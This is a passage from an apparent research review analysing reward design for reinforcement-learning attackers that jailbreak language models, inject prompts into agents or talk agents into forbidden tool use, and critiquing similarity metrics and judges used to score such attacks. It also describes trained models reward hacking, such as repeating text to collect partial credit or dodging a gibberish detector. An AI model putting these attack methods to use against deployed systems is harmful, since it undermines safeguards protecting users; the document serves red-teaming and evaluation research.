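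The tests with safeguard models support the explanation better. A safeguard here is a separate model that screens each prompt before it reaches the target and each response before it reaches the user. Mohammedalamen and colleagues used four, two from the Llama-Guard family and two from ShieldGemma. The dense reward did better in every pairing of target and safeguard, including those with Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya, two targets on which the sparse reward had done better before a safeguard made success rarer.

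When a safeguard blocks a prompt or a response, the program substitutes a fixed refusal. All blocked attempts at the same question then get the same similarity, so neither the dense reward nor the sparse one distinguishes between them. The dense reward can add information only about responses that get past the safeguard but have a similarity below 0.7. Its consistent lead suggests that there were enough of these responses to learn from.

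The researchers also trained for less time in the safeguard tests, stopping at 10,000 steps because each step required several models. With or without a safeguard, a dense reward might perform better early in training and lose that advantage later. Comparing the runs without safeguards at 10,000 steps would help separate the effect of rarer success from that of less training.

### Two descriptions of the rewards

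The study's appendix defines the rewards differently from its main text, and the difference affects what the experiment can show. Let σᵢ be the similarity for question *i*, *N* the number of questions that the agent attacks in parallel and *T* the maximum length of an episode. According to the appendix, the rewards are

*r*(dense) = (highest σᵢ) / *T*

and

*r*(sparse) = (number of questions with σᵢ above 0.7 and no refusal phrase) / *N*.

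By this definition the sparse reward has more than two possible values, like the pooled verdicts that GPTFuzzer uses. With 20 questions it can take 21 values. It is also practically identical to the measure of success. Even at the lowest unattacked rate, 13.8%, all 20 questions would fail only about 5% of the time if they were independent, so this reward would seldom be zero unless the templates lowered the success rate.

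The dense reward, however, would depend only on the best response. Suppose two templates each ask for the endings of 20 detective novels. Template A gets one full answer, with a similarity of 0.90, and template B gets ten, each with a similarity of 0.85. All other responses have a similarity of 0.50.

| | Average similarity | Highest similarity | Share above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | 0.52 | 0.90 | 5% |
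| Template B | 0.68 | 0.85 | 50% |

The average similarity, which the main text gives as the dense reward, ranks template B higher, and so does the sparse reward. The highest similarity ranks template A higher, although A works on only one novel. A reward based on the highest similarity also stops improving once a template works well on a single question. That could explain why the dense agent fell so far behind on Qwen3-4B, even in average similarity, but it doesn't explain the small lead on the Llama models.

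The paper doesn't make clear which definition the program used. The appendix also describes each parallel question as having its own template and episode, which fits poorly with one reward for all of them. An example attack on Llama-3.2-1B is consistent with the division by *T*. Its similarity was 0.78 at the 12th step and 0.93 at the 18th, but its total reward for the episode was 0.47, far too low for a sum of raw similarities.

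If the appendix is right, the two rewards differ in density, in scale, in how they combine questions, and in whether they penalize refusal phrases. The experiment would then compare a flawed dense reward with a sparse reward that is the success measure itself, and the sparse reward's lead on two models would not be evidence against dense rewards in general.

### Bonuses, negative rewards and longer episodes

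Mohammedalamen and colleagues also tried adding a success bonus of 10 or 20 to the dense reward. The agent received the bonus once per episode, when the average similarity reached a set threshold. Neither bonus improved the results on any model, and on Qwen3-4B the agent did slightly better without one.

They conclude that the dense reward already gives the agent enough guidance. That is hard to reconcile with the Qwen3-4B result, where the sparse reward beat the dense one by 17 points. Five raw similarities add up to at most 5, so a bonus of 10 would have outweighed them whenever the agent earned it. If the dense agent had trailed only because it had no incentive to cross the threshold, the bonus should have narrowed the gap. Perhaps the agent seldom earned it, or perhaps the sparse reward's lead had another cause, such as the way that reward combined questions.

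In another test, they subtracted 1 from the similarity, so that every reward lay between −1 and 0. For episodes of equal length, this lowers every total by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged. The new reward is just as dense and accurate as the old one, but the agent did worse with it, most of all on Qwen3-4B. The sign or scale of a reward can therefore affect training in this set-up, and some of the difference between the raw and thresholded scores may have the same cause.

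The researchers compared episodes of 5, 10, 25 and 50 steps and found that the effect of length depended on the model. Longer episodes worked better on both Llama models, where the five-step limit taken from RLbreaker did worst. On Qwen3-4B, five steps worked best, and on Tiny-aya the length made almost no difference. For a fixed amount of training, longer episodes mean fewer fresh starts, since 10,000 steps allow 2,000 episodes of five steps but only 200 episodes of 50. The Llama results may show that resistant models require many successive mutations, and the Qwen3-4B result may show that trying more seeds can work better.

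Without safeguards, the dense reward did best on two of the four models, and longer episodes helped on the same two. In their abstract, Mohammedalamen and colleagues call dense rewards and extended episodes "the primary driver of jailbreaking success", which is a stronger claim than these results support.

Other parts of the attack also mattered. Adding five more mutators to the original five made the agent consistently worse, probably because it had more options to explore with the same amount of training. Training on 20 questions worked better than training on 5 or on all 520. Replacing PPO with DDQN, an algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, made little difference. Mohammedalamen and colleagues show most of these effects only as training curves and don't rank them by size, so their study doesn't clearly establish which one matters most.

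## Other graded rewards and what their tests show

RLbreaker, RL-JACK and the 2026 experiment by Mohammedalamen and colleagues graded responses by similarity to a reference answer. Where a dense reward gave weak results in those tests, the cause could have been the similarity measure rather than density itself. Researchers have also tested other graded scores, including judge ratings, comparisons between attempts and rewards for progress through a conversation. These scores usually helped, often most where successes were rare, but the gains were uneven.

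### Edit distance

The film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues is a clean test of density because a program can check exactly whether the model produced the line. The dense reward is

*r* = max(0, 1 − *D*/*n*),

where *D* is the edit distance in characters and *n* is the length of the longer text. Suppose the required line were "The butler did it". The response "The butcher did it" is two edits away and 18 characters long, so it scores 0.89 despite naming the wrong culprit. "It was the butler" names the right culprit but scores below 0.5. Edit distance is accurate only when the exact wording matters, as it did in this task.

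The table shows how often four models produced the line before and after training:

| Model | Before training | Pass-or-fail reward | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.5% | 99.9% | Over 98% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.5% | 10.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Edit distance helped Qwen2-1.5B much less than Qwen3-1.7B, although the two started at similar rates.

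Clay and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's failure to its starting rate of zero, but this explains only the pass-or-fail result. Edit distance gives credit for near misses, so the model shouldn't have needed to produce the whole line before it could learn. One possible cause is a training penalty that discourages a model from moving far from its original output. The paper concludes that a dense and accurate reward can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows, but every model that improved started at 0.3% or more.

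### Ratings and comparisons by a language model

Few attacks have an exact target text, so a search needs another way to grade failures. One option is to have a judge rate them. Nellessen and Kachman (2026), in *David vs. Goliath*, trained a language model called Slingshot to talk an AI agent into using its tools, such as email, in ways it would normally refuse. A program checks whether the agent took the forbidden action, so the measure of success doesn't depend on a judge. During training, a judge also rates each attempt from 0 to 1 for how coherent its strategy is, whatever the outcome. The reward is

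*R* = (success + rating) × penalties,

where success is 0 or 1. The penalties multiply the reward by 0.5 if the agent refuses and by 0.4 if it ends the conversation, with a further reduction for gibberish.

When trained with the judge's rating, Slingshot succeeded in 67.0% of attempts on the 41 hardest tasks, which were not part of its training. Without the rating, it succeeded in 58.5% of attempts, and the share of tasks solved within ten attempts fell from 80.4% to 63.6%. An untrained attacker succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, so training without the rating produced about 57 points of the 65-point improvement.

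The pass-or-fail reward may have worked so well because success was not very rare in training. Nellessen and Kachman chose training tasks on which an untrained attacker succeeded 6% to 20% of the time. Their method makes 16 attempts at each task. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success at those rates is 63% to 97%.

The effect of the rating is hard to isolate because the version with the rating trained on conversations of up to three turns, while the version without it trained on single messages. Nellessen and Kachman consider this difference unimportant because both formats performed similarly in another test, with peak success rates of 77.4% and 73.1%. But that 4.3-point gap is about half the 8.5-point effect they attribute to the rating.

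The other problem comes from the formula. Without the rating, every failed attempt scores zero, and the penalties have no effect because they multiply the score. With a rating of 0.8, a failed attempt earns 0.8 if the agent doesn't refuse and 0.4 if it does. Removing the rating therefore also removed the information about refusals from all failed attempts. The formula can also rank a failure above a success. A successful attempt with a rating of 0.2 and a refusal along the way earns 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.6, which is less than the 0.8 earned by the failed attempt without a refusal.

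A judge can also compare attempts instead of rating them one at a time. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) takes this approach in AutoInject, a reinforcement-learning attack for prompt injection. A feedback model compares the new attempt with the best earlier one and estimates the probability that the new one is more effective, which can rank one failed attempt above another. AutoInject adds this probability to rewards for a successful injection and for letting the agent finish the user's own task.

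The feedback model receives the two prompts but not the target's responses, so its score is a prediction about the target. Slingshot's rating has the same limitation because it scores the attacker's message. Similarity to a reference answer, in contrast, measures what the target actually did.

The comparison score still helped on the harder of two targets:

| Version of AutoInject | Success on GPT-4.1-nano | Success on GPT-5-nano |
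|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 97.7% | 36.6% |
| Without the comparison score | 95.1% | 25.0% |
| Without training the attacker | 88.3% | 19.4% |
| Without either | 90.5% | 17.4% |

The gain was 11.6 points on GPT-5-nano and 2.6 on GPT-4.1-nano. With 144 test tasks, the larger gain has a margin of error of roughly 10.6 points if the two results are independent. The benefit on GPT-5-nano is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

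In the last two rows, the comparison raised the result by only 2 points on GPT-5-nano and lowered it by 2 on GPT-4.1-nano when the attacker's parameters stayed fixed. Most of the score's value therefore seems to come from training the policy, and little from picking the best of the prompts already written.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also gave the same reward to a search that mutates its best prompt at random. It succeeded less often than AutoInject on every target they compared. Both searches had the same dense feedback and query limit, so this supports the RLbreaker paper's complaint about random mutators. An evolutionary search that uses a language model as its mutator did better. It came close to AutoInject on Qwen3-4B (40.0% against 42.5%) and matched it on Gemma3-4B (35.0%), but reached 13.9% on GPT-5-nano, compared with AutoInject's 36.6%. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr had to reimplement this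 search from a published description, so the original might have performed differently.

### Rewards during a conversation

A graded reward given only at the end of a conversation may not show which message helped. In *TROJail* (2025, presented at ACL in July 2026), Xiong, Li and colleagues trained attackers to hold conversations of up to five turns. Their basic reward is a harm rating of the final response. They call this supervision sparse. The rating can take many values, but the attacker gets only one per conversation.

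One multi-turn method adds two process rewards, which score intermediate steps. The first is zero if the target refuses at that turn and otherwise equals the harm rating of the response. The second is the cosine similarity between the response and the original question, with more weight on later turns. This second reward needs an encoder but no reference answer.

The table compares these rewards with the final rating alone and with a process reward learned from the outcomes of past conversations. The figures are averages over three sets of test questions. An attack counts as successful if a harm classifier flags at least one of three attempts as harmful.

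| Target model | Final rating only | With learned process reward | With the two designed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 65.4% | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2% | 71.1% | 80.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 89.0% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.1% | 93.1% | 92.3% |
| Average | 81.4% | 83.7% | 86.2% |

Nearly two-thirds of the average gain from the designed rewards comes from Gemma-2-9B, the hardest target. The scarcity of successful attacks doesn't fully explain the differences between targets, though, because attack success rose less on Llama-3.1-8B, the second-hardest target, than on Mistral-7B. The learned process reward lowered attack success on Llama-3.1-8B by 8 points, so more frequent feedback can make an attacker worse.

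Xiong and colleagues also tested the two designed rewards separately on Gemma-2-9B. The harm rating, which gives refusals a zero, raised success from 65.4% to 75.5%, and similarity to the question raised it to 70.4%. Adding similarity to the harm rating raised success by only about two more percentage points.

This ranking is surprising because they also found that similarity to the question rose steadily from turn to turn in successful conversations, while the harm rating jumped only at the end. Similarity should therefore have been the better guide to early messages. The harm rating may have helped partly because the process reward includes the final response, which gives the outcome extra weight in training.

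*MJ* (2026) also uses a judge's harm rating as the reward at every turn, and it adds the ratings without discounting. If ratings usually jump only at the end, the earlier ones give little guidance. If they rise sooner, the sum can favour spending extra turns at partial success, as RLbreaker's similarity reward can. TROJail reduces this incentive by subtracting the average process reward from each turn's reward before summing, so an extra turn of average quality adds nothing to the total.

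### Easier targets instead of a new reward

All these methods change the reward so that failed attempts can receive different scores. A designer can instead keep the pass-or-fail reward and make early success more common through curriculum learning, in which the attacker trains on easier problems before harder ones.

Yin and colleagues tested this with prompt injection against two recent models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. When they trained an attacker directly against either one, every attempt scored zero and training stalled. The resulting attackers failed on every test case, even with ten attempts at each. After training against a well-chosen series of easier targets, with the same pass-or-fail reward throughout, an attacker succeeded within ten attempts on 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra.

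The benefit of training on easier targets first depended on which targets were used. Changing the first target cut success against GPT-5.6-Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%, and leaving out an intermediate target cut success against GPT-5.6-Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%. Yin and colleagues conclude that the attacker must already succeed occasionally against each new target when training on it begins. Otherwise, its rewards are all zero again. RL-Hammer, an earlier method that trains against an easy and a hard target together, also scored 0% against both models.

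TROJail's results show a similar limit on what an attacker learns from easy targets. Xiong and colleagues tested each attacker on the three models it had not trained against. The attacker trained against Gemma-2-9B, the hardest target, averaged 84.6%, while the one trained against Mistral-7B averaged 55.9%.

A curriculum still rewards only success at every stage, but what the attacker learns on easier targets has to carry over to harder ones. A graded reward lets the attacker train on the hard target from the start, provided the score identifies which failures are closest to success. Yin and colleagues didn't test a graded reward against the GPT-5.6 models, so it is unclear whether one would have restarted the stalled training.

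Nellessen and Kachman combined the two methods, using the judge's rating and choosing moderately difficult tasks. They trained Slingshot against both an ordinary and a more security-conscious version of the same agent.

### Ways to earn the reward without succeeding

A graded score gives an attacker credit for some failed attempts, so training can reinforce attempts that earn credit without leading to success. Clay and colleagues, who encountered this risk in their harmless mathematics task, write that language models trained on dense rewards often repeat early steps known to earn partial credit. Their reward therefore subtracts 0.3 when the model reasons in circles without reaching the answer. Later steps also earn more than early ones, because equal credit could make stopping halfway attractive.

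In that task, a correct answer earns 1, and a model can earn at most 0.6 without one. The model that averaged about 0.6 without ever solving the problem had apparently learned to collect almost all the partial credit. Someone who saw only the rising reward could have mistaken this for progress towards a solution.

When Nellessen and Kachman removed the gibberish penalty from Slingshot, the attacker often filled its entire 1,024-token limit, mostly by repeating itself. They don't report how often this version succeeded, so it is unclear whether the repetition raised the judge's score, helped jailbreak the target, or simply didn't lower the reward.

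The gibberish penalty is an automatic detector with five rules for signs such as repeated words. Training against a detector creates another opportunity for reward hacking, because the reward rises when the text stops triggering the rules, even if the text hasn't improved. For example, if a rule flags five repetitions of a word, the attacker can learn to use four. The same could happen if a search used a safeguard's classifier as its reward, since the attacker might find text that the classifier mislabels but the target still refuses to act on. Slingshot's success rate is less vulnerable to this problem because a separate program checks what the agent did.

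AutoInject's attacker could learn to write prompts that the feedback model prefers but that fail on the target. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr limit this risk by adjusting the comparison's weight during training so that it doesn't outweigh real successes once they appear.

Slingshot, AutoInject and TROJail all keep a separate reward for the outcome and add the graded score to it. RLbreaker instead trains its agent on similarity alone. Mohammedalamen and colleagues did the same in their dense runs, which did worse than a sparse reward on two of four targets. In the film task, edit distance also replaced the pass-or-fail reward, and it led to fewer exact quotations in the model that had already memorized the line. The gains from the first three attacks are therefore better evidence for adding a graded score to a success reward than for using the graded score alone.

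### What each method costs

The methods also differ in what they require from the attacker:

| Method | Extra work | Access needed | Way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | A short calculation | The exact text wanted | Near misses in wording |
| Judge rating | One judge call per attempt | The conversation | Messages that impress the judge |
| Comparison with the best attempt | One feedback-model call per attempt | Both prompts, and the feedback model's output probabilities | Prompts that only look more promising |
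| Process rewards | Scores for every turn | The response at every turn | Responses that stay on topic without answering |
| Curriculum | Training against several models | Suitable easier targets | Flaws in the check for success |

The graded scores need no extra queries to the target model, because they use text the search already has. GPTFuzzer's pooled verdicts, by contrast, take 100 queries per template. AutoInject allows 260 attempts per task, so it makes up to 260 calls to a feedback model. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr used GPT-4o-mini, a small model, for this. TROJail already rates every response to decide whether to end the conversation, so its process rewards add only a refusal check and an embedding.

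AutoInject's full reward also requires knowing whether the agent completed the user's own task. A developer testing its own agent can check this, but an outside attacker usually can't. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr therefore also developed attacks on one model and tested them on others without using this information.

A curriculum requires the most extra training, since each stage is a full run against another model. Reusing the resulting attacker against other models may make up for some of this. Without further training, the attacker that Yin and colleagues had prepared for GPT-5.6-Terra succeeded within ten attempts on 22% to 95% of test cases against six other models. One more round of training, against Muse-Spark-1.2, raised its success on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%.

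## Whether similarity to a reference measures success

RLbreaker's agent trains only on similarity to a reference answer, so it can learn to jailbreak a model only to the extent that similarity rises with success. Similarity can fail to match success even if the reference answer is complete and correct, and RLbreaker's own results suggest that this happens often.

### Average similarity and judged success

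For each attack, Chen and colleagues report the average similarity of its responses to the reference answers and the share of questions on which GPT-4 judged it successful. RLbreaker had the highest judged success on all six target models but the highest similarity on only three.

| Target model | Attack with the highest similarity | Its judged success | RLbreaker's similarity | RLbreaker's judged success | Rank correlation |
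|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | RLbreaker (0.721) | 74.1% | 0.721 | 74.1% | 0.09 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | RLbreaker (0.796) | 52.5% | 0.796 | 52.5% | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | RLbreaker (0.734) | 36.9% | 0.734 | 36.9% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7b | AutoDAN (0.843) | 73.4% | 0.815 | 100% | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-13b | AutoDAN (0.823) | 80.3% | 0.790 | 91.3% | 0.77 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | GPTFuzzer (0.786) | 56.9% | 0.748 | 100% | 0.71 |

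The last column, which is not in the paper, compares the order of the attacks by similarity with their order by judged success. It is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Each value is imprecise because it is based on only six attacks, or four for GPT-3.5-turbo. It is also unclear which judge produced some of the figures for Llama-2-7b-chat, which has the lowest value. Still, all six values are positive and average 0.60, so similarity gives some information about which attacks work.

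Some of the mismatches between similarity and success are large. On Llama-2-70b-chat, PAIR had the second-highest similarity, 0.701, but succeeded on only 0.9% of the questions, or about three. In a test of whether attacks carry over between models, GPTFuzzer searched against Mixtral and then attacked Llama-2-7b-chat. Its average similarity on that model was 0.764, higher than RLbreaker's 0.721, but it succeeded on 15% of questions while RLbreaker succeeded on 74%.

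An attack can also have nearly the same average similarity on two targets but very different success rates. RLbreaker averaged 0.734 on GPT-3.5-turbo and succeeded on 37% of questions, while on Mixtral it averaged 0.748 and succeeded on all of them. PAIR succeeded on 72% of questions on Vicuna-7b, although its average similarity there (0.679) was lower than on Llama-2-70b-chat.

These averages, however, don't show how similar individual responses are to the reference. Suppose every failure on Llama-2-70b-chat scored 0.70 and every success scored 0.88. PAIR would then average 0.70 and RLbreaker 0.79, close to the reported figures. Similarity would separate successes from failures perfectly, even though PAIR's average looks too high.

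This explanation doesn't work for Mixtral. RLbreaker succeeded on every question there, so its average score of 0.748 presumably describes successful responses. GPTFuzzer averaged 0.786 despite failing on 43% of the questions. Either its failures scored higher on average than RLbreaker's successes, or its successes averaged at least 0.81. In the second case, equally successful responses got different scores depending on which attack produced them.

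### The narrow range and the 0.7 cut

Much of the similarity between two texts comes from their topic, which helps explain why a plain refusal can score about 0.6. When the perplexity filter stopped every AutoDAN attack on Llama-2-7b-chat, the responses still averaged 0.60.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues found averages of 0.41 to 0.64 when they sent the questions without any attack. Those averages include some successes, which score at least 0.7 by the study's definition. Subtracting them gives an upper limit on the average score of the failures:

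| Target model | Average similarity, no attack | Upper limit for failures | Average after training with the dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Tiny-aya-global | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

Small changes in similarity can accompany large changes in success. On Llama-3.2-1B, average similarity rose by 0.05 while the success rate rose from 14% to 37%.

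A narrow range of scores does no harm in itself, because stretching the scores to run from 0 to 1 would not change the choices of a search that only ranks prompts. The gap between successes and failures does need to be large relative to the random variation that comes from wording. Suppose successes score 0.1 higher than failures on average, and wording shifts each score by a typical 0.05 (one standard deviation). A randomly chosen failure then outscores a randomly chosen success 8% of the time. If wording shifts the scores by 0.1, this happens 24% of the time.

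The narrow range also can't explain why the dense reward did so badly on Qwen3-4B, because failures there averaged at least 0.35 below the cutoff, the widest gap of the four models.

The 2026 study also uses the 0.7 cutoff, together with a check for refusal phrases, to define success. To pass, a response has to score only about 0.1 higher than the average failure on Tiny-aya, but about 0.35 higher on Qwen3-4B. The same success rate may therefore mean different things on the two models.

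PAIR's results on Llama-2-70b-chat suggest that such a definition can be lenient. If the scores were spread evenly around their average of 0.701, about half the responses would pass a 0.7 cut. Chen and colleagues found that 42.5% of all the responses contained no refusal phrase. If the two properties were unrelated, about one response in five would count as a success under the 2026 definition, whereas GPT-4 accepted one in a hundred.

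### Valid answers that score low and empty ones that score high

Suppose developers have trained a model never to give recipes, and someone runs a search to get a cake recipe out of it, using a chocolate cake recipe as the reference. A response with a complete recipe for lemon cake would be a success, even though its ingredients and many of its steps differ from the reference. An essay on chocolate cake with no quantities or instructions would be a failure, but it could easily score as more similar to the reference than the lemon cake recipe does, because it shares much of the reference's vocabulary.

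Chen and colleagues concede that their reward can miss valid answers that differ from the reference. They use this to explain why RLbreaker had lower similarity on Mixtral than the two genetic attacks. They also acknowledge that a question may have several valid answers, but see no need to collect them all because the references are used only for training.

One remedy is to store several references and score each response by its highest similarity to any of them. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier attack evaluation that did this with three references. If one of the references were a lemon-cake recipe, the valid answer in the example would score high. But each added reference also gives empty responses another text to resemble, so more of them may be wrongly counted as successes.

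Both errors probably depend on the questions. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu et al., 2024) criticizes AdvBench, the source of RLbreaker's questions, for repetitive and poorly posed requests. A vague request has many valid answers, so a single reference covers few of them. Souly and colleagues wrote their own questions to be specific and have answers that people can check, so these questions should also suit comparison with a reference.

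*JULI* (2025) reports that gibberish and responses that only express agreement often score highly on BERTScore, a related measure that compares the embeddings of individual words.

### Negation and refusal in embeddings

An answer can also share almost every word with the reference and contradict it. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a harmless example with two long sentences about research grants that agree and differ by only two words. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

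*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) found the same weakness in a case closer to RLbreaker's reward. It compared a reference answer with a model's conclusion and with the reference's own negation. The conclusion was the most similar, but the negation came second. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls this negation blindness and treats it as a general weakness of text embeddings. These examples used different encoders from RLbreaker's, so the exact scores may not carry over.

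The encoder doesn't necessarily ignore the word "not". *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), which studies encoders that handle both images and text, found that adding "not" moved an embedding by 31% of its length in a fairly consistent direction. But if both embeddings have the same length, a move of that size leaves their cosine similarity at

1 − 0.31²/2 ≈ 0.95.

The information is present in the embedding, but the cosine hardly changes.

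Refusals should score lower than contradictions because they leave out most of the reference's content. "I can't tell you who did it" has less in common with the reference than "The butler didn't do it" does. The averages of about 0.6 or less for failed attempts fit this expectation. Negation blindness matters more for responses that comply but get a vital detail wrong, such as whether the butler is guilty. Raising the threshold would exclude many correct answers before it excluded these responses.

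### When a useful ranking is enough

One reply to these objections is that a training reward only has to rank attempts well enough for the agent to learn, because a judge decides later which attempts succeeded. RLbreaker's ablations give this some support, since the agent trained on similarity did better than random choice.

For each harmful question, Yang and colleagues collected one good reference answer, four harmful responses and eight that were safe, irrelevant or useless. They tested whether nearly 20 existing measures ranked the harmful responses above the other eight. ROUGE and METEOR, two old measures that count words and phrases shared with the reference, did better than judges based on language models. The judges tended to overrate responses that agreed to help but contained nothing useful, even when instructed not to. The best existing measure scored only 0.823 out of 1.

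This result may not carry over to embeddings, which measure something other than shared wording. The responses were also fixed in advance, whereas a search keeps changing its prompts to raise the score.

The reply fails if some mutators raise similarity without raising success. In this invented example, successful responses score 0.75 on average:

| Mutator | Success rate | Average score of failures | Average reward |
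|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten | 20% | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Expand | 5% | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Expanding the prompt leads to long, evasive responses on the right topic, so the agent learns to prefer that mutator. At test time, an accurate judge would reject the evasions and report a success rate of 5%, but the agent would have missed another mutator that works four times as often.

Errors that affect every mutator equally do less harm. If failures scored 0.60 for every mutator, expanding would earn 0.61 on average and shortening 0.63, so the agent would still rank them correctly. But the difference is only 0.02. If wording typically shifts scores by 0.1, the agent would have to try each mutator about 190 times before the expected difference reached the usual 95% threshold for statistical significance. With an accurate pass-or-fail reward, it would need to try each about 35 times.

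Similarity does worse here because all failures score the same on average, so it doesn't reward progress toward success. A similarity reward can beat an accurate pass-or-fail reward only if it gives higher scores to failures that are closer to success. The averages in the RLbreaker paper and the rankings in *HarmMetric Eval* don't show whether it does, because they don't identify which failed prompts led to successful ones after further mutation.

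Mohammedalamen and colleagues can't rely on a later judge, so an error in the similarity measure affects both their training and their reported results.

### Empty jailbreaks

The reply also holds only if the judge is accurate. Souly and colleagues drew attention to inaccurate judging in 2024, after they tried to reproduce an attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent responses. They call these empty jailbreaks, because the model doesn't refuse but gives the attacker nothing useful.

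Their evaluator, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the response is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the ratings, originally from 1 to 5, are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0. A convincing response with no specific information scores 0.5, while the most specific and convincing answers score 1.

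To test the evaluator, five people rated 1,361 responses to 17 kinds of jailbreak. The table compares their ratings with several automatic scores, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column shows how well each method ranked the jailbreaks used against GPT-3.5 Turbo.

| Evaluation method | Average difference from human ratings | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Absence of refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
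| GPT-4 rating of harmfulness | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT with written criteria | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The check for refusal phrases tended to rank the worse jailbreaks higher. Souly and colleagues explain this by showing that jailbreaks can make a model less capable. They applied 37 jailbreaks to an unaligned model, which answers harmful questions anyway, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also tested GPT-4o on harmless multiple-choice questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals tended to lower answer quality the most. A poor answer usually stays on topic, so a similarity reward might not penalize it much either.

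RLbreaker's judge isn't designed to detect empty answers, because its instructions don't cover whether the response is specific or complete. Yang and colleagues give nearly identical instructions as an example of a narrow standard based only on whether the content is unsafe.

On Mixtral, RLbreaker's responses were only modestly similar to the references, but its success rate as judged by GPT-4 was 100%. The responses may have been valid answers that differed from the references, as Chen and colleagues suggest, or GPT-4 may have accepted responses that sounded dangerous without answering the question.

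### Judges tested on attacked models

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the kind of responses that attacks produce. They ran five attack methods against four open-weight models and collected more than 6,000 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges did little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, which had done well in the StrongREJECT comparison, was right about 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to unmodified questions and 58% of the time on Gemma-27B's.

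For some kinds of request, the judges agreed nearly unanimously but were consistently wrong. Human ratings of harmfulness also stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, which suggests that some attacks were optimizing a signal with little connection to real harm.

These errors can change which attack looks best. Schwinn and colleagues corrected the reported success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that people also considered harmful. With a precision of 25%, a reported success rate of 90% becomes 22.5%. In one comparison, best-of-N sampling had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. Best-of-N sampling tries up to 10,000 variations of a question, so the judge has many chances to accept a harmless response by mistake.

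The study's accuracy figures don't apply to all responses, because people labelled only those that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful. This removed the plain refusals, which are easy to classify and can inflate a judge's overall accuracy. For example, if 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, a judge that classifies 99% of those correctly but only 55% of the rest is 94.6% accurate overall, even though it is close to guessing on the responses that matter most. It is also unclear how often StrongREJECT was wrong, because the paper reports 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but gives these as 78% and 22% of the total, which is the wrong way round.

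Judges did much better in other recent results. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels on two existing datasets. One of the six, JADES, splits a question into parts and scores each one. On 400 responses, some of them refusals, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier.

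The absence of refusals in Schwinn and colleagues' sample explains only part of this difference. Mu's second dataset also excludes refusals, yet JADES and StrongREJECT reached 95.2% and 93.0% on it. But only 73 of its 330 responses were successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 78%. The responses also came from a single model, GPT-4o mini, and most of the models in the first dataset are even older.

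A search is likely to produce responses more like those that Schwinn and colleagues tested, because it makes many attempts and stops at one that a judge accepts. Even with the more favourable figures, a search could often record a false success. JADES wrongly accepted 5.8% of the failures in Mu's first dataset. If a search got 30 failed responses to a question and each had an independent 5.8% chance of acceptance, it would have an 83% chance of recording a false success. The real chance would be lower if most of the responses were plain refusals.

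Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several accepted responses per question, whereas RLbreaker stops at the first. With a precision of 25%, collecting five accepted responses instead of one raises the chance of having at least one real success from 25% to 76%, if the errors are independent.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues cite this study as a reason to leave judges out of their evaluation. But its evidence against judges doesn't support the alternative they chose. Schwinn and colleagues didn't test similarity, and the check for refusal phrases was the most biased method in the StrongREJECT comparison. Having people label a sample of responses from each of the four target models could show how many of those scoring above 0.7 answered the question.

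## Risks of taking the reference from an unaligned model

A similarity score can be wrong even if the reference answer is sound, for instance when a question has several valid answers. RLbreaker, RL-JACK and the 2026 study by Mohammedalamen and colleagues take their references from an unaligned model, which adds another source of error because the model may refuse the question or answer it badly. This method also leaves researchers with a stored collection of harmful answers.

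### References that are refusals

In the RL-JACK paper, Chen and colleagues assume that a model without safety training will answer harmful questions. They acknowledge in an appendix to their RLbreaker paper that such models sometimes refuse. When the reference is a refusal, a refusal by the target model matches it almost perfectly and earns a high reward, while a real answer earns a low one.

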